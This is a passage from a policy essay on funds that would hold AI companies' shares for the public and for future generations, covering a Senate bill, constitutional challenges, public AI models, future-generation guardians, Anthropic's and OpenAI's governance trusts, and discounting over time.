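Such a fall is a real possibility. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that American share prices were historically high in August. It compares the AI boom with earlier booms in canals, railways and internet companies, several of which ended in crashes even though the technology proved valuable. Eight large technology companies with AI businesses account for more than 40% of the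 value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares. Many households already own shares in these companies through their pensions, so a crash would reduce their savings and the fund's payments at the same time, and probably tax revenue too.

People who depend on wages may want more AI shares. If AI replaced a large part of human work, wages could fall while AI profits rose, and a payment from those profits would make up for some of the lost income. This insurance is worth most to people who own no shares. On this argument, the fund concentrates on AI deliberately, because a fund that held mostly bonds and retail shares would not rise enough when people needed it.

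A fund that holds AI shares as insurance against job losses could fail in two ways. AI might take people's jobs while competition between developers kept the price of AI low, so that the companies earned little. Or AI could disappoint and the fund would shrink, which would be much less painful because most people would keep their jobs. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread job losses from AI as of July 2026, so the case for insurance depends on what may happen later.

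A fund could start with AI shares and gradually exchange some of them for shares in companies outside AI, as founders often diversify after selling part of a company. The fund would lose some of the insurance that AI shares provide, but it would have a better chance of having something to pay out in 2060. The no-sale clause makes this difficult if it encourages the commission to keep every share it receives.

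### The effect on investment

Investors who lose half of a company have reason to invest less in the next one. A single transfer of shares would not undo the investment in today's chips and models, as supporters of the bill can point out, but it would still discourage new investment unless investors believed the government would never do it again. They could not believe that under this bill, because the tax applies to every later issue of shares and to every new company that grows large enough.

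Suppose the public fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company needs another $10 billion for chips. It sells $10 billion of new shares and has to give the fund the same number for free. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the new investors own $10 billion, the fund owns $55 billion, and the original private shareholders own $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. Those shareholders would agree to the sale only if they expected the chips to be exceptionally profitable.

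Norway avoids this problem by paying the same share of an oil company's costs as it takes of the proceeds. The Senate bill would work similarly when a company invested its own profits, since half of those profits would already belong to the public. But when a company raised money by issuing new shares, the fund would receive half of them without contributing anything. Congress could fix this by letting the fund buy half of each new issue at the market price, but the fund would then need cash.

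Companies could also borrow to avoid issuing shares, but a company with heavy debts is more likely to fail and leave its shareholders with nothing.

The $200 million threshold would penalize companies for growing past it. A startup worth $5 billion with $199 million of AI sales would owe nothing, but another $2 million of sales would cost its owners shares worth about $2.5 billion. Many companies would hold back sales or divide the business to stay below the threshold, although the bill counts companies under common control as one. A tax that rose gradually with profit would not have this effect.

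Less investment in AI might not be bad. The Congressional Research Service worries that heavy spending on AI could draw money away from other industries and end in a damaging crash. Some people would also welcome slower progress for safety's sake. But a tax on new shares is a crude way to slow AI down, because it would discourage new companies from challenging established ones that can pay for research out of their profits.

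### The constitutional question

The Congressional Research Service warns that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional. The main dispute would be over whether the transfer is a tax or a taking. Congress has broad power to tax, but under the Fifth Amendment the government must pay for private property it takes for public use.

The bill calls the charge an excise on AI business. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporations as an excise on doing business in corporate form, which helps the government's case. The government also doesn't have to compensate people for the taxes it collects, and a court might see little difference between demanding money and demanding newly issued shares.

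Opponents would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support raisin prices, the government had required growers to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, often for little or no payment. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers kept a claim on any money left over from the raisins' sale. A law that demands 50% of each company's shares, along with votes and board seats, looks rather similar. The government could reply that the raisins already existed and belonged to the growers, whereas the shares would be new, but existing shareholders would still lose half of their claim on the company.

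Even if the courts accepted the charge as a tax, they might decide that a tax on simply owning shares is a "direct" tax rather than an excise. The Constitution requires direct taxes, other than income taxes, to be divided among the states according to population, which would be unworkable here. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court upheld a one-time tax on the foreign earnings of American-owned companies but expressly avoided deciding whether Congress may tax wealth or holdings.

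If the government had to pay market prices for its half of the companies, it would owe $7 trillion, more than all the taxes it collected in 2025. A donation of shares avoids the question of payment, provided it really is voluntary. Congress could also tax AI profits in cash and use the proceeds to buy shares on the open market. Such a fund would grow more slowly, but it would have a stronger legal basis and could buy shares in any industry from the start.

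### People outside the United States

People outside the United States would receive nothing from the fund, even if they lost work to the same AI models.

Some of these funds would also lose money. Norway's oil fund owned more than 1% of Nvidia in 2025, and the bill would roughly halve the value of that holding. The American public would gain part of what Norwegians had saved for future generations. Foreign pension funds and individual investors would lose money in the same way.

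Americans can reply that a national government is responsible first to its own residents, and that Norway does not share its oil money equally with the world either. Other countries can tax AI companies on what they sell there or build their own funds. Britain, for example, launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in its own AI startups, and Chinese government funds have invested in AI companies for more than a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service. These options work better for rich countries than for poor ones, which may have few AI sales to tax and little money to invest.

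Company funds can pay people in any country. Anthropic has not limited its fund to Americans, but its shares would provide very little per person if everyone were included. Paying out 5% of $88 billion each year would give each person on Earth about 53 cents a year. The money would probably do more good if it went to a few poor regions or to research that benefits many countries.

### Building public models instead

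Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, have argued since 2023 that governments should build AI models themselves. They want a public option that anyone can use and that competes with commercial models rather than replacing them. Its developers would be open about how they made it and democratically accountable to the public.

Under the proposal, a public agency would train a model, hold its weights and decide who may use them, whereas a fund with half of OpenAI's shares would still have to persuade the rest of the board. A good public model would also limit what companies could charge. A wealth fund, by contrast, pays out more when AI companies keep their prices high, so part of each person's dividend would come from what they and their employers had paid for AI.

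A public fund that owns shares in AI companies conflicts somewhat with a free public model, because the shares would lose value if the model took customers from commercial ones. People who use AI a lot might prefer the free model, while those who rarely use it might prefer the fund's dividend.

The main objection to a public model is that governments may struggle to keep up, as Switzerland has with Apertus. A government that runs a model could also interfere with its answers on political questions. The openness that Sanders and Schneier demand would make such interference easier to detect, especially if outsiders could inspect the training data and test the weights.

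The computing would be cheap compared with a $350 billion payout. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $190 million at recent rental prices. Even if research, staff and failed experiments made the project ten times as expensive, it would cost $1.9 billion, or less than $6 per American. If the fund could raise enough cash for the payout, Congress could pay for a new public model every year and still have more than 99% of the payout left. Serving the model to the whole country would cost more, and the government would have to compete with private companies for people who know how to build one.

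## Who acts for future generations

People alive today would decide whether to spend an AI fund's income on a new public model, on hospitals or on payments to voters. Someone born in 2060 cannot vote against that decision, or sue or dismiss a careless trustee. Lawmakers have tried to protect people not yet born by restricting how a fund may be used and by appointing someone to represent them.

### Locks and published accounts

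A legislature can forbid itself to spend part of a fund, as Alaska did in its constitution, but an ordinary law gives weaker protection than a constitution. In 2001 Ireland set up a National Pensions Reserve Fund, paid 1% of national income into it each year, and banned withdrawals before 2025. After the country's banks collapsed, parliament changed the law, and the finance minister directed the fund to put €20.7 billion into two of them. The ban failed even though most of the future pensioners were already adults who could vote.

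A rule that locks up the principal also suits shares better than chips. A trustee who could never sell a chip would end up holding obsolete hardware, so the rule would have to protect a sum of money or a level of service instead.

Independent trustees can resist a raid on a trust's assets, while politicians like those who influenced Nauru's trust would not. But trustees can also be careless, and outsiders need information to detect this.

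The *Santiago Principles*, a voluntary code of 24 principles for sovereign wealth funds, deal mainly with disclosure. A fund that follows them publishes its purpose, withdrawal rules and main financial results, and has its accounts audited every year. Western governments had pressed for a code because they feared that foreign states would buy companies for political reasons. The principles therefore do more to reassure the countries where a fund invests than to protect the fund's future owners.

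They have probably made funds more open, since many members now publish assessments of how well they comply. But nobody can punish a fund that falls short. Libya belonged to the group that drafted the code, and its fund lost about $1.2 billion on trades it had made with Goldman Sachs in early 2008.

An AI trust's accounts would have to cover more than an oil fund's do. Readers would need to know how old the chips are, how much money the trustee has saved to replace them, and when someone last checked that the archived models still run.

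### Guardians for people not yet born

The American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss proposed in the 1980s that each generation holds the planet in trust. Each generation is a beneficiary, entitled to use what it inherited, and also a trustee for those who follow. She concluded that each generation has a duty to keep resources varied enough that later people have choices, pass the planet on in no worse condition than it received it, and give its own members fair access.

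Weiss's trust includes culture and knowledge as well as nature, so it could plausibly cover AI. The duty to preserve choices suits an archive of old models. The duty to maintain quality could apply to a public computing service, but it makes little sense for a particular chip, which will be obsolete in thirty years.

The planetary trust has shaped how lawyers and diplomats talk about later generations, but no court enforces it as such. Weiss also suggested giving future people an official representative, and Wales has gone further with this than most countries. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to monitor those bodies. The commissioner cannot block decisions but can review a public body's work and make recommendations, and the body must publish its reply.

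Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a plan to build a motorway across wetlands near Newport. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it. Howe's arguments may have helped, but one of the reasons Drakeford gave was the cost, which would have been well over £1 billion. The law has been less useful in court. Also in 2019, a judge refused to hear a challenge under the law to a school closure, on the ground that its duties were general and aspirational.

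Guardians with stronger powers have not lasted. In 2001 Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could in practice delay bills by asking for time to study them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament left the post empty and later abolished it. Hungary created a powerful ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the office to a deputy's post about four years later. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but politicians have more reason to remove a guardian who gets in their way. An AI trust could make removal harder by having a court appoint the guardian and by paying the guardian's salary from its own income.

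### Going to court

A guardian who can sue does not need to persuade a minister. American federal courts, however, hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government in 2015 for promoting fossil fuels. The climate scientist James Hansen joined the case as guardian for "future generations". The plaintiffs argued partly that the government held the atmosphere under the public trust doctrine. In 2020 an appeals court accepted that some of them had shown an injury and its cause. But it dismissed the case two to one, because the majority thought that judges had no power to order and supervise a national plan to phase out fossil fuels. The plaintiffs tried to revive the case, but the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025, and it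 never went to trial.

*Juliana* encouraged similar cases, and some succeeded. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people relied on a clause in Montana's constitution that guarantees a clean and healthful environment. They won at trial in 2023, and the state's supreme court upheld the result in 2024.

A court can also give future generations standing and still do little for them. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of unborn generations. The children's lawyers never took the case to trial, and the court cancelled no licences.

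The beneficiaries of an AI trust would have an easier case than the *Juliana* plaintiffs. If a trustee sold a computing centre to a friend at half its value, a judge could cancel the sale or make the trustee repay the difference without redesigning the economy. Courts also have long experience with unborn beneficiaries, because family trusts often include grandchildren who don't exist yet. Since 1958, English judges have been able to consent to changes in a trust on behalf of unborn people, generally only if the changes benefit them. American courts can appoint a guardian to represent such people in a particular case.

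Someone has to notice when an AI trust is breached, bring the case and pay the lawyers, so the law that creates the trust should name that person.

### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists for humanity's long-term benefit, which plausibly includes people not yet born. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect four of the company's seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Under the charter in force shortly before the IPO, the company also had to warn the trustees before certain major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model (loops 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The trustees could then ask their directors to object.

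*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus for the share sale gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found nothing in the prospectus that clearly requires managers to ask the board before they release a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that the choice of five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

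Anthropic says the trustees own none of its shares and are paid only for their time. They serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew, and choose their successors after consulting the company. Of the five trustees Anthropic introduced in 2023, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained by October 2026. The other trustees at that time were a national security specialist, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat was vacant. Mowshowitz considers this a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

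*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to be Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar did anything improper, but his move raises a question about independence, because a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy it. The Senate bill would put its commission under a five-year ban on such moves.

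The trust can also lose its majority on the board. Jay Kreps, a director it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and by late October the trust had not filled his seat. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Under the charter that loops describes, the chief executive could normally break a tie.

The trust can count on filling only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board by itself. When it appoints a director to one designated seat, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee.

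The founders control the other three seats through their own special share. That share disappears once the company holding it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share never expires (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

It is harder to say who could change the trust. Morley and colleagues explain that under the 2023 terms, the majority of stockholders needed to override the trustees was to grow as the trust gained power, because the company would need less room to experiment and the stakes would be higher. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which the company had not published. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees.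 If so, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it when they agree.

Ordinary citizens have little chance of joining the stockholders who can enforce the trust, because even a 1% stake would cost about $17.5 billion at the company's valuation after its first day of trading.

Citizens can at least read what the company publishes. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, noted that the trust's governing terms were still secret. The prospectus, published four days later, revealed much more. Anthropic (2026) has also promised a yearly report on its public benefit, which ends with comments from the trustees. These steps are useful, but the company chooses how to measure its own success.

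### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls the OpenAI company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received 26% of the shares, which would be worth $260 billion if OpenAI were worth $1 trillion. The foundation could sell some of those shares and buy others that are likely to last longer, as an oil fund does. Anthropic's trust couldn't do this because it has nothing to sell.

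State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, and those of California and Delaware used this power to negotiate over OpenAI's reorganisation. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum OpenAI signed with California lets a safety committee within the foundation stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety standards. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' profits. Delaware secured similar terms.

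Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the deal protects the public better than earlier plans, which would have left the foundation mostly giving grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill worries that they will be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who was one of Anthropic's first trustees, also serves only on the foundation's board, but he attends meetings of OpenAI's company board without a vote. Under OpenAI's usual procedure, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee must step in to block a release.

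Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He argued that the money had created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI's leaders broke it by building a business for private gain. In May 2026 a jury in California found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a trust. Musk said he would appeal.

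Deadlines like this one are reasonable in most disputes, because witnesses forget and other people come to rely on what has happened. But these deadlines are a serious problem for later generations. If a trustee gives away an asset in 2030 and the limit is three years, the time to sue will have run out decades before a person born in 2060 can hire a lawyer. Only an attorney general or a guardian can sue in time on that person's behalf.

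| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| What it owns | One share with no claim on profits | 26% of the company in 2025 |
| Power over the board | Elects four of seven directors, one subject to a check | Appoints and removes every director |
| Weights and chips | Belong to the company or its suppliers | Belong to the company or its suppliers |
| Who can enforce its purpose | The company and some stockholders, under the 2023 terms | State attorneys general |
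| Who chooses its leaders | The trustees, after consulting the company | The foundation's own board |

The foundation has the stronger legal position, because an attorney general can take it to court. But today's voters elect the attorneys general in both states. The foundation's purpose, that AI should benefit all of humanity, doesn't specify how much of its $260 billion the directors should leave for 2060.

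### How much to save for people who may be richer

Hartwick's rule is meant to keep consumption from falling. But if AI makes later generations much richer, saving for them transfers money from poorer people to richer ones.

Economists often approach this problem with a rule that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save:

r = δ + ηg

- r is the yearly rate at which a later dollar loses value compared with a dollar today.
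- δ (delta) is how much less people's welfare counts for each year it lies in the future.
- η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as its owner gets richer. At η = 1.5, a dollar is worth only about 35% as much to someone who has twice as much to spend.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.

Ramsey thought δ should be zero and called it "ethically indefensible" to count people's enjoyment less because it comes later. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% in a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, to allow for the chance of human extinction.

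With δ = 0.1% and η = 1.5, growth of 2% a year gives

r = 0.1% + 1.5 × 2% = 3.1%

and growth of 10% gives 15.1%. The value today of a dollar that arrives in 30 years is e^(−30r), which falls quickly as growth rises.

| Growth (g) | Discount rate (r) | Consumption after 30 years | Value today of $1 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.1% | 20 times as high | 1 cent |
| 2% | 3.1% | 1.8 times as high | 39 cents |
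| 0% | 0.1% | The same | 97 cents |
| −2.3% | −3.4% | Half | $2.74 |

Saving is worthwhile when the money will earn more than r. At 2% growth, a fund that earns Norway's expected 3% almost breaks even, so it matters little whether the trustee saves the next dollar or spends it. At 10% growth, the same fund would still turn $1 into $2.46 after 30 years, but that would be worth less than 3 cents today. The trustee should then spend the dollar now, perhaps on people who have just lost their jobs.

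Such rapid growth would probably raise investment returns too. A fund that earned 15.1% would break even again, and one that held shares in the most successful AI companies might do better. The case against saving is therefore strongest when a fund invests cautiously during a boom.

Nobody knows which growth rate to use. If 2% and 10% are equally likely, a dollar in 30 years is worth the average of 39 cents and 1 cent today, or about 20 cents. This implies a discount rate of 5.3%, well below the 9.1% a trustee would get by averaging the discount rates for the two cases. Most of the 20 cents comes from the slow-growth case, because people would need the money more than they would after fast growth.

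Some people may also gain nothing even when average consumption grows quickly. Suppose consumption doesn't grow for a tenth of the population but grows by 10% a year for everyone else. A future dollar for someone in the poorer group is worth 97 cents today, but a future dollar divided equally among everyone is worth only about 11 cents. A trust that expected such a future should save to pay the people left behind rather than to fund a universal dividend. A very rich society could also help its poor through its own taxes, without any savings from 2026, but whether it would do so depends partly on how much political power the poor still had.

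The risk of catastrophe can favour either saving or spending now. If a war or an AI disaster cut consumption in half, a dollar in 30 years would be worth $2.74, so even a 10% chance of this would add 27 cents to the value of saving. But the savings would have to survive the catastrophe. Shares in AI companies might be worthless after an AI disaster, while stores of food or a diverse set of foreign assets would be safer. The risk of extinction raises δ and favours spending on prevention now, because savings are useless if nobody is left to spend them.

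The Ramsey rule leaves out power, because g measures only consumption. Citizens of some Gulf monarchies are among the richest people in the world and still cannot vote their rulers out. People in 2056 could likewise consume twenty times as much as people today and have no say in how the most capable AI systems treat them. Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable, but it does not reduce the value of a vote on a company's board, and may increase it if the company becomes more important.

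This is probably the best reason to keep something for later generations even if AI makes them rich. It is a reason to keep votes, legal rights of access and archived models rather than money. Anthropic's trust holds votes and almost nothing else, so it would be a bad way to help the poor of 2060, but it makes more sense as a way to preserve some influence for them. They would benefit only if the trustees at that time used the influence on their behalf.

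### Rules that outlast their reasons

Any rule strict enough to stop a government from raiding assets held for future generations can also block a justified change in how those assets are used. The Irish government's use of its pension fund in the banking crisis can be seen as a raid or as a justified change. Future pensioners lost savings that the law had promised to leave alone, but they might have lost more if the banks had closed. A law that parliament could not change would have blocked this use of the fund even if it was justified.

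The law has long limited people's power to control property after their death. In England, most private trusts can last no more than 125 years. Charitable trusts can last forever, but courts can redirect them when their purpose becomes impossible. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery became illegal while lawyers were still arguing over the will. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts let the money go to help people who had been freed.

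AI trusts are likely to need this kind of repair sooner than most, because the people who write them know so little about what they are regulating. A trust deed written in 2026 might forbid the trustee from publishing any weights, even though the old weights might be harmless and useful to historians by 2040. It might also name "humanity" as the beneficiary and omit AI systems, which some people think could have interests that matter.

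Trustees who choose their own successors can also become a problem. When Anthropic's founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, the trust's share will remain. The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but it could also leave a small, unelected group choosing most of the directors of one of the world's most powerful companies for as long as the company exists. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", so the prospectus provides for the trust's share to end. But that flexibility also makes it easier to remove the trust when it becomes inconvenient.

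Several countries allow important changes but require a delay or broad agreement. Rules like these can force a government that wants to raid a public fund to survive an election or persuade its rivals first. In Norway, members of parliament must propose a constitutional amendment before an election, and two-thirds of the next parliament must approve it. Norway has not put its oil fund's spending limit in the constitution, but it could. The Canadian government cannot make major changes to the national pension plan without the agreement of at least seven of the ten provinces, representing two-thirds of the population.

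Delays of this kind suit an oil fund, whose shares will still be there after the vote, but a cluster of chips would lose most of its value if trustees had to wait four years for permission to replace it. An AI trust would do better to make its purpose and its minimum saving rate hard to change, and leave the trustees free to sell chips, buy shares or retire a model whenever they need to. The guardian could challenge a bad sale in court afterwards, with the power to recover the money even if it was too late to get the machines back.
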